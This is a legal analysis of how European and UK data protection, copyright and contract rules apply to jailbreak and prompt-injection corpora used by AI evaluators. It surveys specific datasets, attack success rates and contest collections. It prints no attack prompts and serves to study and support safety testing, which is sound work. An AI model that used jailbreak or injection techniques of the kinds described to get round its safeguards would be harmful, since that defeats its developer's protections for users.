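# Legal constraints on collecting and sharing adversarial AI test data in Europe

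## Jailbreak corpora and the European rules that apply to them

A jailbreak is an input meant to make an AI model produce what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. A jailbreak corpus is a stored collection of such inputs, sometimes with the models' replies and details of who posted the inputs. AI companies build these corpora to test their own models, and so do independent evaluators, who are people or organizations outside the developer that test a model's safety.

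Jailbreak prompts often come from real people writing on a forum, in a chat server or to a chatbot. Those people may have privacy rights and copyright in what they wrote. The platforms have terms of service, and so do the commercial models an evaluator wants to test with the prompts. In Europe, four bodies of law matter most. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Copyright protects individual texts, and a separate EU database right protects substantial investment in a collection. Contract law makes terms of service binding. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems and models, mainly regulates the companies that build and deploy them.

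### Why evaluators need them

The usual measure of a safeguard is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past it. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) warns that this rate can change from one session to the next and can mislead when testers compare different applications. A fair comparison needs at least a fixed set of prompts, which early jailbreak research often lacked. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), which set out to build a shared benchmark, criticizes existing studies for calculating success rates in incomparable ways and says that many withheld their prompts, so nobody could repeat the work.

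In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put the same 264 harmful requests to eight models, first plainly and then reworked with known jailbreak techniques. On average, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Without the plain version, a tester can't tell whether the jailbreak broke a safeguard or the safeguard never worked. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack, and Maple and colleagues don't yet know whether those models are robust, the scoring is off, or the models refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak.

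Evaluators can also rerun old prompts to check whether a developer has fixed known weaknesses. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested popular jailbreaks on three successive versions of the model behind ChatGPT. The average success rate fell from 68.5% on the March 2023 version to 10.3% on the November version. A corpus therefore goes out of date. Evaluators who want to know how current models fail have to keep collecting prompts, and each new round of collection raises the legal questions again.

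Filters meant to catch jailbreaks before the model answers them are classifiers that learn from examples. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) reuses data gathered by Shen and colleagues, with 1,405 jailbreaks and 13,735 ordinary prompts. The ordinary prompts are included because a useful filter must also let such prompts through. They matter legally too, since a corpus built this way includes the writing of many people who never attempted a jailbreak.

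### Four kinds of corpus

Where the prompts come from decides a good deal about which rules apply.

The best-known corpus of scraped prompts comes from Shen and colleagues, most of whom work at CISPA, a German research centre for information security. They gathered 15,140 prompts, dating from December 2022 to December 2023, from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. The prompts came from 7,308 user accounts, only 803 of which had posted a jailbreak. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the corpus's repository under the MIT licence, a permissive licence written for software.

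In their ethics statement, Shen and colleagues describe the material as publicly available and report that their institution's review board did not consider the work human subjects research. They also promise not to try to identify anyone. But by their count, 469 of the 1,405 jailbreaks, a third, came from Discord servers that require an invitation link, and some posters there had explicitly asked that the prompts not be spread to public platforms. That part of the corpus is hard to describe as publicly available, and an ethics board's decision doesn't settle whether the GDPR applies.

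This dataset no longer represents current attacks. A larger successor is JailbreakDB, which *SoK* (2025) introduces as a public dataset merging 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources, with more than a million harmless prompts included. Each row contains the prompt and a source label, with no column for the prompt's author. This removes an obvious identifier, but the prompts themselves may still contain names.

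Some datasets consist of logged conversations, collected by running or observing a chatbot and keeping what people type. WildChat began by offering free access to OpenAI's models to users who agreed to share their chats, and its first version held a million conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) describes its successor, WildChat-4.8M, which runs from March 2023 to July 2025 and carries ODC-By, an open data licence that requires attribution. After removing records that probably came from shared networks, Hicke and Tomlinson had about 2.5 million conversations. The dataset includes each user's country, state and hashed IP address (a scrambled code that stays the same for the same address). They used these fields to link conversations that might belong to one person. They also found that WildChat over-represents expert users, which makes it a poor guide to how ordinary people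 talk to chatbots.

A newer collection, *sharetrawl* (2026), falls between logging and scraping. It contains 244,484 conversations that people had published through share links from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and other assistants. The maintainers found the links on the open web, so the people who published them never agreed to be in a dataset. An AI classifier labelled 1,173 conversations as jailbreaks, about one in 200. The maintainers approve each dataset user by hand, remove conversations on request and license the collection for non-commercial use under CC BY-NC 4.0.

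**Contest entries.** Organisers of red-teaming contests invite the public to attack a model, usually for prizes. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes one such contest, which collected more than 600,000 prompts from over 2,800 participants. Its datasheet describes the data as free and available online but names no licence. Most entries are anonymous, but a smaller part of the dataset links several prompts to the same entrant.

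Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a later contest of the same type, *LLMail-Inject*, around a simulated email assistant. Its 839 participants made 461,640 attempts, which included 208,095 distinct prompts. The organisers released everything under the MIT licence, with team codes in place of names, and had warned entrants in the rules that their entries might become public. Both contests dealt largely with prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that a model is handling for somebody else, rather than with jailbreaking in the strict sense, but the legal position is much the same. Unlike a scraper, an organiser can agree terms with participants before collecting their prompts.

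Organisers may withhold data even when they are able to publish it. In a 2026 contest, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, published only 95 of the 8,648 successful attacks. They gave the full data to the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. They limited publication because of the danger of misuse, which would have applied even if they had met every legal requirement.

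JailbreakBench is an open-source example of a corpus built around prompts written by researchers. Its core is a list of 100 harmful requests, 55% of them original and the rest from earlier datasets, with 100 harmless requests on matching topics. Chao and colleagues added an archive of jailbreak prompts and model replies. Researchers who write their own prompts have the fewest problems with other people's privacy and copyright, at least until they also borrow prompts from others. The JailbreakBench archive, for example, includes prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted and voted on jailbreaks, and Shen and colleagues scraped 79 prompts from the same site.

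The 2026 MLCommons benchmark is a successor to earlier work in this group, though Maple and colleagues selected its attacks from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions instead of inventing new ones. They do not publish any of the exact prompts, which only authorised auditors and trusted researchers can review.

The four kinds mix in practice, and a licence on the finished dataset may not cover everything in it. *sharetrawl* explains that its licence covers the compilation and the maintainers' labels, while the users and models wrote the conversations and the original platforms' terms continue to apply. The same caution makes sense for any corpus with borrowed text, because researchers can license only the rights they hold.

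### Four acts, several bodies of law

Whether a jailbreak corpus is legal depends on which activity is in question: collecting the material, storing it, running the prompts on a model, or releasing the result. An evaluation team can have good legal grounds for one of these and none for another.

| Act | GDPR | Copyright and database right | Terms of service | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Applies if the material includes personal data | Applies to copying texts or a substantial part of a database | The scraped platform's terms | Little direct effect |
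| Storing | Applies for as long as the team keeps personal data | Limits which copies the team may keep, and why | Some terms require deletion | Little direct effect |
| Running prompts on a model | Applies if prompts or replies include personal data | Can apply to prompts that other people wrote | The AI provider's terms, often the main constraint | Research exemption; testing duties on some developers |
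| Releasing | Applies to publication and to private sharing | Publishing needs its own permission or exception | Terms of both the platform and the AI provider | Little direct effect |

The GDPR column is the fullest because the regulation defines "processing" so broadly. *PETLP* (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025), a study of the rules on using social media data in AI research, points out that collecting posts, storing usernames, cleaning a dataset and publishing results all count. Copyright rules vary more across these activities. EU law has exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital text and data to find patterns or other information. These can allow a researcher to copy posts for analysis, but that does not include a right to put the posts online.

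Jailbreak research differs from other work with social media data because the evaluator also runs the prompts on a model. This involves a second company, the AI provider, which can close the evaluator's account whether or not the original scraping was lawful. The model's replies are also new material and may include a real person's name, so even a corpus of entirely original prompts can end up containing personal data.

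### What is binding and what is not

Much of what lawyers cite in this area does not bind anyone, so it is worth knowing which texts do.

EU regulations, such as the GDPR and the AI Act, apply directly in every member state without a national law to put them into effect. A directive requires each member state to achieve a result through its own legislation. The text and data mining exceptions come from the 2019 Copyright Directive and the database right from a 1996 directive, so researchers in Berlin and Paris follow the German and French versions of these rules, which can differ in detail.

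The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what EU legislation means. National courts send it questions during a case and must follow its interpretation when they decide the dispute. In many cases, one of the Court's Advocates General first publishes an opinion that proposes an answer. The judges often agree with the opinion, but it isn't binding.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, publishes guidelines on how it reads the GDPR. A court may disagree with them, but these authorities also investigate complaints and impose fines, so a researcher who ignores the guidelines takes a real risk. Draft guidelines deserve less weight because the Board can still change them after consultation. Both draft and final guidelines get a lot of attention in this field because, as Oh and colleagues note, the GDPR leaves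 concepts such as "scientific research" broad and often undefined.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR and other data laws in a package known as the data omnibus. The proposal is still pending, so it has no legal force. The AI omnibus, a separate set of amendments to the AI Act, received final approval in June 2026.

The United Kingdom has its own versions of most of these rules. It kept the GDPR as national law and has its own database right. Its copyright exception for text and data analysis predates the EU's and covers only non-commercial research. New judgments of the EU Court of Justice do not bind UK courts, and the UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. A team with members in London and Amsterdam may have to comply with both UK and EU law.

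### An invented example

Suppose a team in an EU member state wants to know how well three commercial chatbots resist the jailbreaks now in circulation. It gathers 12,000 posts, with usernames and dates, from a public forum and a chat server that requires a login. The forum's robots.txt file, which contains instructions for automated visitors, bars crawlers. The team runs the prompts from the posts on the three chatbots and saves 30,000 replies. It wants other evaluators to be able to use the resulting data.

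The case is fictional but plausible, since Shen and colleagues also combined open forums with closed chat servers, then tested the prompts on six models. The example adds restrictions on access. Anyone may read the forum posts, but the site's owner has posted a file disallowing automated access. The chat server may have no such file, but every member has had to log in and probably accept some terms.

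According to Oh and colleagues' analysis, a public university, a non-profit evaluator and a start-up that build a corpus from the same posts, prompts and replies are in different legal positions, at least when collecting the data. A qualifying research organisation can rely on a text and data mining exception that overrides contractual restrictions, whereas a commercial company remains bound by the platform's terms. GDPR duties apply to all three, though a university with a public research mandate may have a different legal basis for using the data. The non-profit is the hardest to classify because it may do the same work as a university laboratory without having a university's legal status.

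## When prompts and chat logs are personal data

The GDPR applies to a jailbreak corpus only if the corpus contains personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A natural person is a living human being, so companies and the dead are excluded. A corpus can contain both rows that are personal data and rows that are not. A 2025 court ruling also made clear that the same row can be personal data for one holder and not for another.

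The most detailed official reading of the definition is the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which is still a draft. The Board adopted it for public consultation on 7 July 2026, and the consultation closed on 30 October according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The final text is meant to replace a 2014 opinion that predates the GDPR by two years, as the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains.

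### The definition in its parts

"Information" includes opinions, guesses and falsehoods. The GDPR gives people a right to correct wrong data about themselves, which would make little sense if personal data had to be true.

In the EDPB's terms, information can "relate to" a person by its content, purpose or effect. A medical record relates to the patient by its content. A car's service record relates to the mechanic by its purpose if the garage uses it to judge how hard the mechanic works. Taxi location data relates to the drivers by its effect if it shows when they take breaks, even if the company only wanted to plan routes. In a jailbreak corpus, content is usually enough, since a post with a username records what somebody wrote. Purpose could matter too, for example if an AI company compared a corpus with its own logs to find users and suspend them.

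Identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that someone could treat them differently. This doesn't require a legal name. In one of the Board's examples, an advertising firm knows web users only by a code derived from their devices, but still identifies them because it can follow each one from site to site and choose which adverts to show. A forum username works in much the same way, since other members can reply to the account, block it or read everything else it has posted. Ordinary details can also identify someone in combination. Many people on a street may be wearing black suits and many may be walking dogs, but perhaps only one is doing both.

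Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, a person is "identifiable" if someone could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used. Under the Court of Justice's case law, a method doesn't count if the chance of identification is insignificant in practice because the method is illegal, impossible, or takes disproportionate time, cost and labour. The Board reads "means" broadly, to include anything from reading a document or searching the web to running a very complex analysis. It expects AI agents to make many of these methods cheaper.

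The Board also cautions against treating data as anonymous because its holder has no motive to identify anyone. Motives change, and people sometimes identify others by accident. Shen and colleagues' promise not to identify the people whose posts are in their corpus was a sensible precaution, but on this reading it did not make the data anonymous.

### Public posts and deleted usernames

The definition does not exempt information that is already public. Oh and colleagues conclude that social media posts are personal data whether or not they are public, because the test is whether they can identify someone. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another draft from July, lists discussion forums and social media among the public sources that scrapers use, and warns that many such sites are likely to contain personal data. That draft covers private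 organisations that scrape data to train generative models, so most of its advice applies to evaluators only by analogy.

Anonymity can be harder to achieve when the extra information needed to identify someone is on the open web, because the EDPB assumes that anybody may be able to use it.

Deleting usernames from a corpus often fails to hide the authors' identities, because a reader can paste a distinctive sentence into a search engine, find the original post and see who wrote it. The search takes a few seconds, and a timestamp in the corpus helps to confirm the match.

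The search won't always work. Search engines that obey the invented forum's robots.txt file may not have indexed the posts, although the forum's own search probably covers them. Search engines can't reach posts on the chat server, but the server's other members can. Popular jailbreaks also circulate in many copies, so a search for one may bring up a dozen accounts without showing which one the team copied it from or who originally wrote it.

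For less obvious cases the draft anonymisation guidelines contain a technical test with three criteria:

- **No Record Isolation:** the data contain no combination of values unique to one person.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can match the data with other data about the same person.
- **No Inference:** the data don't allow a specific and meaningful conclusion about one person.

Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. Data that fail one need further analysis but may still be anonymous. Verbatim posts do badly on the first two criteria. A long post is nearly always unique, and the Board considers linkage unlikely mainly where the information has not been recorded elsewhere, which a scraped post necessarily has been.

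Oh and colleagues go further and call true anonymisation unachievable for social media data. That claim seems too strong for a short stock prompt that hundreds of accounts have posted, but it is about right for long posts and conversations.

Replacing usernames with codes is pseudonymisation, which makes the data harder to link to a person, but not impossible. Codes that stay the same across rows, like WildChat's hashed IP addresses, have the further drawback of showing which rows belong together. In the EDPB's terms, those rows then form one larger record, and larger records are more likely to be unique.

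If even one person in a dataset remains identifiable, the Board would treat the entire dataset as containing personal data unless its parts are handled separately. An evaluation team therefore has good reason to keep prompts it wrote itself in a different file from scraped posts.

### Five records from the invented corpus

The table applies the definition to five records that the invented team's corpus might contain. It also covers two kinds of personal data that are subject to stricter rules. Article 9 covers special-category data, such as data on health and political opinions. Article 10 covers data on criminal convictions and offences, which an organisation may process only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it.

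| Record | Personal data? | Special-category data? | Article 10 data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic prompt, no author | Usually not, unless the text leads to one poster | No | No |
| Same prompt with username and timestamp | Yes, about the poster | No | No, for a generic prompt |
| Prompt naming a politician | Yes, about the politician | Yes, if it reveals political opinions | Possibly, if it alleges a crime |
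| Chat log in which a user mentions an illness | Yes, if someone can identify the user | Yes, on the same condition | No, unless it also mentions an offence |
| Model reply that invents facts about a real person | Yes, about that person | Depends on what the model invented | Possibly, if it invents a crime |

A generic prompt does not name or describe anyone. It might still relate to its author, as a trace of something that person did, but this matters only if somebody can find the author. They generally can't if the prompt is in wide circulation. However, a long and unusual prompt that appears in a single forum thread may be traceable to its author, even with the username removed.

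Adding the username and timestamp turns the prompt into a record that a particular account posted a jailbreak at a particular time. Article 10 becomes relevant if the prompt also suggests that its author is committing a crime, for instance by asking for help with a fraud already under way. In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court of Justice held that the rules on offence data cover information about criminal proceedings against someone even if no conviction follows. It is less clear whether those rules also cover a reader's suspicion based on a forum post.

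Deleting the poster's username doesn't make a prompt anonymous if it names a politician, because the record is also about the politician. The definition of personal data covers politicians like anyone else. A request for a speech in a politician's style contains very little information about them, but the EDPB treats a dataset containing a person's name as a simple case of data that are clearly not anonymous. If the prompt mentions the politician's party or views, it also reveals political opinions, which are special-category data. The GDPR's exception for special-category data that people have manifestly made public themselves may apply here. The exception affects whether the team may use the data, but doesn't change their special-category status.

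The chat log might be a conversation that a user pasted into the forum to show how a chatbot behaved. Even without a username, long conversations tend to reveal a town, a job or an age, which together may identify one person. If the user mentions a parent's illness, the log also contains the parent's health data, even if it doesn't name the illness. Oh and colleagues read recent Court of Justice rulings to mean that the possibility of inferring a protected attribute is enough to make data sensitive, whether or not the inference is correct. On that reading, the name of a medicine could count as health data.

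The EDPB cites the Court's ruling in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) for the rule that a dataset mixing special-category and ordinary personal data counts as special-category data throughout, unless the holder can process the parts separately. A single log containing special-category data can therefore change the status of the whole dataset.

The last record comes from the team's own testing. Suppose a chatbot falsely replies that a named local official was once convicted of fraud. The reply is still information about the official, so the GDPR applies even though the claim is false, and storing it may also breach the GDPR's accuracy principle. It is uncertain whether Article 10 covers an invented conviction, so a careful team would assume that it might. The model could also invent a person who shares a real person's name. A common name alone wouldn't identify the real person, but a name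 with the right employer and town might. The team may not have read all 30,000 replies, so it could be holding such records without knowing it.

### Pseudonymised data after *EDPS v SRB*

If the team replaces every username with a code, keeps the list of codes to itself and gives the corpus to another evaluator, the data are still personal for the team. Whether they are also personal for the recipient depends on a judgment that the Court of Justice delivered on 4 September 2025.

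The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked shareholders and creditors of one such bank for comments. It passed pseudonymised comments to the consultancy Deloitte without having told them that Deloitte would be a recipient. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform people. The EU's General Court annulled that decision in 2023, but the Court of Justice later set aside the General Court's judgment. The case concerned a regulation that applies only to EU institutions, but its text closely follows the GDPR, so A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data* treats the ruling as a precedent for both.

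The Court held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions, as Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) reports. But it rejected the idea that pseudonymised data are personal data in every case and for everyone. The comments could fall outside the definition for Deloitte only if Deloitte could not undo the pseudonymisation. According to Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025), Deloitte also had to be unable to identify the authors by other means, such as cross-checking against other information.

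The cross-checking condition is the difficult one for someone who downloads a jailbreak corpus. Comments sent privately to an EU agency are not on the web, but forum posts usually are, so a downloader without a list of codes can often find the poster with a search engine. A downloader who could identify the poster but has not tried does not meet the condition. The ruling is more useful for material that nobody has published elsewhere, such as contest entries or private chat logs, provided that the text itself doesn't reveal who wrote it.

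Whether the prompts are personal data for a recipient also depends on the recipient's role. According to the EDPB, a laboratory that labels them on the team's instructions has to assess this from the team's point of view, so they are personal data for that laboratory. An independent institute that uses the corpus for its own research can assess it from its own point of view.

Data that are not personal in the institute's hands may become personal if it passes the corpus on. The Board considers data personal for a transfer, and indirectly for the holder too, where the holder is reasonably likely to transfer them to someone who may be able to identify the people in them. Putting a corpus on a public website makes it available to anyone, including members of the chat server who remember the posts.

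Many dataset licences forbid users to identify anyone. The Board does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal prohibition, because the parties can change or ignore it. Such a ban can support technical measures but can't replace them. Data that were anonymous for the recipient may also become personal again if a list of codes leaks or search tools improve.

The ruling helps the original collector less. The Court judged the SRB's duty to inform people by what the SRB knew when it collected their data, and at that point it knew who they were. Organisers of a jailbreak contest also collect text directly from the people who write it, so they should tell entrants who will receive their entries, even if the recipients will see only codes instead of names. A team that scrapes posts has a separate duty to inform people, with wider exceptions.

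### The proposal to change the definition

The Commission proposed the data omnibus, which news reports usually call the Digital Omnibus, two months after the judgment. The proposal would have added the holder-by-holder approach to Article 4(1). Information would not be personal data for an organisation that had no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if another organisation could do so. It also would not become personal data for the first organisation merely because a later recipient might identify someone, which is hard to reconcile with the Board's position on transfers. A new Article 41a would have let the Commission specify when pseudonymisation takes data outside the GDPR.

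Supporters of the change wanted a narrower and more predictable law. The law firm White & Case (2026) argues that the broad reading of identifiability in *Breyer*, an earlier Court of Justice case, made firms treat large quantities of information as personal data. When the member states moved to drop the new definition, the D9+ business federations (2026), from eleven countries including Ireland, Spain and Poland, objected that this undermined some of the package's most important simplifications. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that the body that enforces a law should not be the only one to define its scope.

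The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the proposal in a joint opinion. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they wanted a definition of what personal data are and thought that listing what personal data are not would create more uncertainty. They also objected to letting the Commission decide the scope of data protection law through implementing acts. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as quoted in White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the removal of both provisions.

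The critics are more convincing about transfers, where the proposal went beyond the judgment. If every holder could disregard what the next one might do, an evaluator who can't identify the posters could pass a corpus to someone who can, without having any GDPR duties over the transfer. The supporters have a point about predictability, because the present test requires a small team to estimate the abilities of everyone who might obtain its data.

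On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed their negotiating position in the Council and kept the existing definition. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the overall position, although the German objections Rudl describes concerned cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. The Council's text also adds provisions on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable.

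Reporters disagree about how significant this is. White writes that the definition stays as it is, while Rudl writes that it is unchanged only on the surface. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes the outcome as a relative definition of personal data. These accounts may be compatible. Truth on the Market pointed out that the Council's June draft removed the holder-by-holder test from Article 4(1) but kept it in a recital, the part of an EU law that explains its provisions without creating rules. *EDPS v SRB* already requires something close to that test, so keeping the old wording does not bring back a definition under which pseudonymised data are personal for everyone.

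The choice between the two versions would probably matter little for verbatim forum posts, because under either one a recipient can identify many of the posters with a search engine. It could matter more for coded chat logs and contest entries that are passed from one recipient to another. Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments.

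## Who counts as a researcher under European law

The GDPR and EU copyright law both make allowances for research, but research status under the GDPR depends on what a team wants to find out and how it goes about it, while under copyright law it depends mainly on the kind of organisation doing the work. A start-up that studies jailbreaks could therefore be doing scientific research under the GDPR but not qualify as a research organisation under copyright law if a forum's users complain that it copied their posts.

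Researcher status eases some GDPR duties on reusing and keeping personal data, and it gives access to the copyright exception that overrides contractual bans on text and data mining.

### The GDPR test: the activity

The GDPR has no definition of scientific research. Its Recital 159 calls for a broad reading that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research. The most detailed official interpretation is the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft that the Board adopted in April and opened for comment until 25 June. The Board accepts the broad reading but adds that the concept "may not be stretched beyond its common meaning". It lists six factors that help to show whether a project is genuinely scientific:

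1. Method: the team works systematically, normally with a hypothesis and a research plan. Exploratory work can have a stated objective instead.
2. Ethics: the team follows the ethical standards of its field, which exist to protect participants from harm.
3. Verifiability and transparency: other people can criticise the methods, data and conclusions, normally through peer review, and the team shares its results, either now or later.
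4. Independence: the researchers choose their own questions and methods and are free to publish. They have academic qualifications or proven experience in the field, or work under someone who does.
5. Objectives: the work aims to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing, even if it also serves a commercial interest.
6. Contribution to knowledge: the work could add to what science knows or apply existing knowledge in a new way.

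If a project meets all six factors, the team can presume that it is scientific research. If it doesn't, the controller (the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data) must justify calling it research and be able to prove that it is. The Board sets no minimum number of factors, though each additional one strengthens the case. A project presumed to be research still needs a legal basis for processing the data.

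Companies can qualify as researchers. In one of the EDPB's examples, a fictional start-up called GSPM AI studies bias in generative AI models. It applies for money from a foundation that requires established methods, ethical review and public results, then partners with a university faculty and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. The EDPB counts this as scientific research even though the company may use the findings commercially. A retailer that analyses its customers' purchases to plan its marketing does not qualify, because it does not share the results or add to scientific knowledge.

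The start-up example is encouraging for companies that work on AI safety, but it is an easy case because GSPM AI can point to a foundation's rules, university researchers and a university ethics board. The example doesn't show how the Board would treat a company that ran the same study alone.

Jailbreak research also fits the factors less clearly than a clinical trial, another of the Board's examples. Patients in a trial agree to take part, whereas people whose prompts are scraped usually don't know that anyone is studying them. A data protection authority might want more evidence of ethical conduct than the review board decision that Shen and colleagues cite.

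Openness is difficult because some of the data could help people do harm. Maple and colleagues, for example, restricted access to their prompts. The Board accepts "legitimate limitations" on access and gives intellectual property and trade secrets as examples. Preventing misuse would presumably count too, but the draft doesn't mention it in this context.

Much of the work on a corpus is collecting, filtering and labelling text before any experiment begins. The Board accepts these preparatory steps as research if they have a clear scientific objective. It takes a similar view of repositories that hold data for future projects, and expects their operators to limit access to certain fields of research, and possibly to qualified researchers. An archive that anyone can download without conditions would fit that description less easily.

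### The copyright test: the body

Article 2(1) of the 2019 Copyright Directive defines a research organisation as a university, including its libraries, a research institute or any other entity whose primary goal is to conduct scientific research or to provide education that involves such research. The organisation must also work on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in its scientific research, or have a public-interest mission recognised by a member state.

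A further requirement is aimed at laboratories that are independent only on paper. A body doesn't qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and enjoys preferential access to its results. The article itself requires both elements, so an organisation can still qualify if a company without decisive influence sees its results early, or if a company with that influence gets them when everyone else does.

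Recital 12 of the directive is slightly stricter. It describes companies whose structural position, such as being a shareholder or member, gives them control, and whose influence *could* lead to preferential access. An evaluator with a powerful corporate member would therefore be wise to guarantee equal access in writing, rather than rely on the fact that the company has never asked for an early copy.

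The activity still matters under copyright law, because the exception for research organisations covers only text and data mining for the purposes of scientific research, a phrase the directive doesn't define. Wolters Kluwer's *Mission without definition no more?* points out that the strongest hint of its meaning in EU copyright law is that scientific research covers both the natural and the human sciences. That doesn't help decide whether a routine safety test is research.

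The best-known dispute concerns LAION, a German non-profit that compiled a huge public dataset of links to captioned images. In 2024 a Hamburg court held that Germany's version of the research exception covered LAION's copying of a photograph to build the dataset. The photographer objected to LAION's ties with an AI company, but the court was not satisfied that the company had both decisive influence and preferential access. The decision suggests that building a dataset can count as research and that links to industry don't necessarily rule out the exception. It doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and Wolters Kluwer expects the Court of Justice to consider the case.

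### Five test cases

Suppose five different bodies each build the invented corpus and run the same tests. The judgments below cover typical cases, and different funding or publication plans could change several of them.

| Who builds the corpus | Scientific research under the GDPR? | Research organisation under copyright law? | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public university | Almost certainly | Yes | Ethical treatment of people who never agreed to take part |
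| Non-profit evaluator funded partly by AI developers | Probably | Probably | The developers' influence |
| Start-up selling red-teaming | For some projects, but not for routine client work | Almost never | Confidential results under the GDPR, profit under copyright law |
| Unaffiliated hobbyist | Possibly | No, though some national laws help | No qualifications or ethical review; not an organisation |
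| Government AI institute | Probably | Probably, if research is its main purpose | Independence under the GDPR, primary goal under copyright law |

The public university faces little risk under copyright law unless a company controls one of its laboratories. Ordinary partnerships are allowed, and Recital 11 of the directive even lets research organisations rely on private partners to carry out the mining. A professor's spin-off company does not share the university's status as a research organisation. For GDPR purposes, the university should keep a record of the team's ethical reasoning, including how the team treated posts from the closed chat server.

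For the non-profit evaluator, the conditions attached to funding matter more than the amount. Under the GDPR factors, a developer's grant is compatible with independence if the evaluator chooses what to test and can publish unfavourable results. A contract that lets the developer block publication is a serious problem. Under copyright law, the risk arises when a developer appoints much of the board and also receives the findings first.

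The difficult case in between is an evaluator that would have to close if one developer stopped paying but gives that developer no formal power. The recital's examples of shareholders and members suggest that financial dependence alone isn't decisive influence, although a court could disagree. It might also be unclear whether the evaluator's primary goal is research if most of its staff spend their time on confidential tests for the same developers, since that looks more like the work of a testing service than a research institute.

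A start-up can do research under the GDPR, but a typical red-teaming contract isn't a good example of it, because the client decides what to test and the report stays secret. The start-up has a much better claim if it separately designs a study across several models, has outsiders review the ethics and publishes its findings. The GDPR test applies to the activity, so the start-up could use the same corpus for research in one project and to sell a service in another.

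Copyright law doesn't have that flexibility. A start-up that pays profits to its owners is not a research organisation, however good its science is. It could work as a university's technical partner or set up a non-profit arm, but the arm would not qualify if the parent company controlled it and saw the results before anyone else.

The Board allows "proven experience or recognition" to stand in for a degree, which may help a hobbyist who has discovered many jailbreaks. But a hobbyist usually has no ethics committee, research plan or peer review. Lacking these doesn't rule out research status under the GDPR, but the hobbyist has to justify in writing a status that a university could mostly presume.

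The copyright directive's definition covers a university, an institute or "any other entity", and a private individual is hard to fit within it. Some member states' exceptions cover more people. Germany extends its exception for text and data mining in research to individual researchers who pursue no commercial purpose. This may cover a hobbyist in Berlin whom the directive's definition would not, though a court might not consider the hobbyist a researcher.

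The corporate influence rule is less of an obstacle for a government AI institute, because it concerns companies and not ministries. The institute may well also have a public-interest mission recognised by its own state. Under copyright law, the difficulty is whether its primary goal is scientific research or something else, such as advising ministers and checking products. Under the GDPR, the difficult questions are whether officials choose the conclusions as well as the topics, and whether the institute ever shares its results. Classified findings would weaken its claim to be doing research, although purely national security work may fall outside the GDPR.

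The UK has left the EU, so its AI Security Institute can't rely on a mission recognised by a member state. The institute works mainly under British law, which has different tests for who counts as a researcher.

### The British definition

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a definition of scientific research to the UK GDPR. It covers any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether publicly or privately funded and whether commercial or not. Technological development, fundamental research and applied research are included if they meet that description. Public health studies must also be in the public interest.

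The British definition is looser than the EDPB's test. It does not explicitly require independence or publication, though a court might consider both when deciding what a reasonable person would call scientific. The start-up benefits most, because it could argue that a carefully designed jailbreak study is scientific even if a client commissioned it and the report is confidential. That argument would remain hard to make for a quick check of whether yesterday's prompts still work.

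British copyright law also draws the line differently from EU law. Its exception for text and data analysis covers anyone with lawful access to the material, including a hobbyist, as long as the purpose is non-commercial. A London start-up could therefore count as a scientific researcher under data protection law but fall outside the copyright exception because its work is commercial. A start-up in the EU would also fall outside the EU's exception, but because of the type of organisation it is.

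### The definition proposed in the data omnibus

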